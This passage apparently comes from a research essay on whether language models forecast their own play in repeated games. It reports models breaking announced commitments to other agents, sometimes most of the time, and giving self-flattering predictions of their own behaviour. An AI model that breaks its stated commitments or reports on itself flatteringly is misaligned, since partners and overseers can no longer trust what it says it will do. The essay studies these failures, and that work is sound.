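GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, in which one agent has to bear a cost or everybody loses. It broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and 33 to 38 percent by the fifth, but it had planned to break only 4.5 percent of the announcements it broke. Sincerely announcing one move and making another looks naive, but the agent may have failed to predict its own reaction to the others' announcements, which it heard before it moved. If another agent has offered to volunteer, the best response is to leave the job to that agent. Present bias cannot explain the change of move, because the cost and the benefit come in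 the same round.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, assigned the models their promises. A model that breaks an assigned promise has not mispredicted its own move, because it made no prediction.

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Some treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Each model acted as if the others used announcements the way it did. In the perception-perfect outcome, players make a similar assumption about forecasts.

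Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the prisoner's dilemma and similar two-player games, in which GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once. A naive player facing such a partner would lose nothing from her wrong forecast, just as with grim trigger. None of these experiments tests a threat that lowers the payoff of the player who carries it out, so we don't know, for example, whether a model that says it would sue would do so.

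### Where a wrong forecast would come from

A model may mispredict itself because it has learned about other agents instead. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. Text written before a model existed can only describe its predecessors and other agents, including people. For example, in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model was asked why it had switched from a sooner payment to a later one, and it explained how humans tend to value immediate rewards.

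This kind of error can run in the opposite direction to naivety. Suppose a model has no present bias but, because its training data includes many accounts of human procrastination, predicts that its later self will have a β of 0.5. In the lawsuit example, it would predict that it won't sue, since it expects to weigh a cost of 6 against a benefit of 4.5. A partner who believes this prediction breaks the agreement. The model then weighs 6 against 9 and sues. From the day of the breach, the relationship is worth 2.7 to the model, compared with 10 if the partner had kept the agreement. The model's pessimism therefore invites a breach, whereas a naive player's overconfidence could prevent one.

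Behaviour can also shift as the conversation gets longer. In a game about a common fishing ground, Claude broke 95 percent of its announcements in the first round and 41 percent in the last. In the common-fund game, Claude and GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly all of their announcements to breaking a tenth or fewer. These agents saw the results of each round and may have been adapting to them. A forecast based on the first round would have been much too pessimistic. In other games or longer conversations, agents may instead break more of their announcements over time.

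Drift and naivety cause losses with different partners. Suppose a model cooperates with a grim-trigger partner for ten periods and then begins to defect because of the accumulated text. With δ = 0.9, it expected the relationship to be worth 10 but gets about 7.2. The naive player correctly forecasts that she will keep cooperating with this partner.

Later training can change the behaviour that a model has learned to forecast. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The gains did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. Repeating the training might not fix the outdated predictions if a model uses its forecast when it chooses. Each new round could make the last forecast wrong, as happened to the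 agent that kept updating its forecast in Asheim's small task.

An update would look to a partner like a sudden change in the model's play on a single date, in all of its relationships at once and regardless of the temptation to defect. The old version might have predicted its own moves perfectly but wrongly assumed that it would still be playing, much like the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues.

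The tendency to give a flattering account of oneself is the closest of these errors to naivety, because it biases predictions in a consistent direction. Against tit-for-tat, a model with this tendency would probably predict that it would make amends promptly, as would a naive player. Their predictions differ when the patient move does not look kind. In the lawsuit example, the naive player expects to sue, while a model that expects to behave well might predict that it would let the matter drop. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that models generally tend to give answers that reflect well on them. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, models gave higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

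A model is not naive if its forecasts of its own play vary from round to round, sometimes too patient and sometimes not patient enough. Against tit-for-tat, the naive player never makes amends, but such a model would do so in the first round in which it expected further delay.

### Whether β and β̂ can describe a language model

Some evidence suggests that language models have no stable time preferences for β to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the size of a later reward. A model with consistent preferences would choose the later reward more often when it is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested did not, including several that reason before they answer.

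Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on investments with a deadline. The options paid $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum met the deadline. The model they studied most closely, with 4 billion parameters, still picked the larger sum about half the time, largely depending on the order in which the options appeared. If a researcher changed the order between an advance question and a later one, this model would seem to reverse its preference, and the resulting β would reflect the order of the options.

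The strongest models in the same test chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time, so the incoherence is not common to all language models. Some smaller Claude models also reached that level, but with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. The parameters that Abels and colleagues fitted to a model's play in one game also helped to predict its choices in the others. When they instructed models to care about particular outcomes, the weights they estimated from play correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. β can summarize a model's choices in this way without representing anything inside the model. *EconEvals* handles incoherent choices sensibly by reporting how consistent the choices are alongside each estimate.

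The case for a stable β̂ is stronger in one respect, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave much the same forecasts of their own behavior when asked again. But different models also gave similar forecasts, so one β̂ might fit nearly all of them while their βs differ.

No published study appears to measure both β and β̂ in the same language model. The game against tit-for-tat is one way to do it. Cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 in the current round and raises it by b in the next, where b has been 2 so far. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, a model that cares only about its expected score has a δ of 0.9. It cooperates if 0.9βb is at least 1, and it predicts that it will cooperate in a later round if 0.9β̂b is at least 1.

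A researcher could vary b and find where the model's play and its forecast each switch to cooperation. If a model began to cooperate at b = 1.4 but predicted cooperation from b = 1.15, its β would be about 0.79 and its β̂ about 0.97. A sophisticated model might cooperate at a lower b than its β implies, as the sophisticated player did by planning to be slow to make amends, but its forecasts would match its play. Unlike with people, researchers could also copy the conversation, ask one copy for the forecast and let the other play, so that making the forecast could not influence the move. A gap between forecast and play that kept the same sign across prompts and repetitions would be evidence of naivety. If the sign changed with the wording, the gap would probably be noise.
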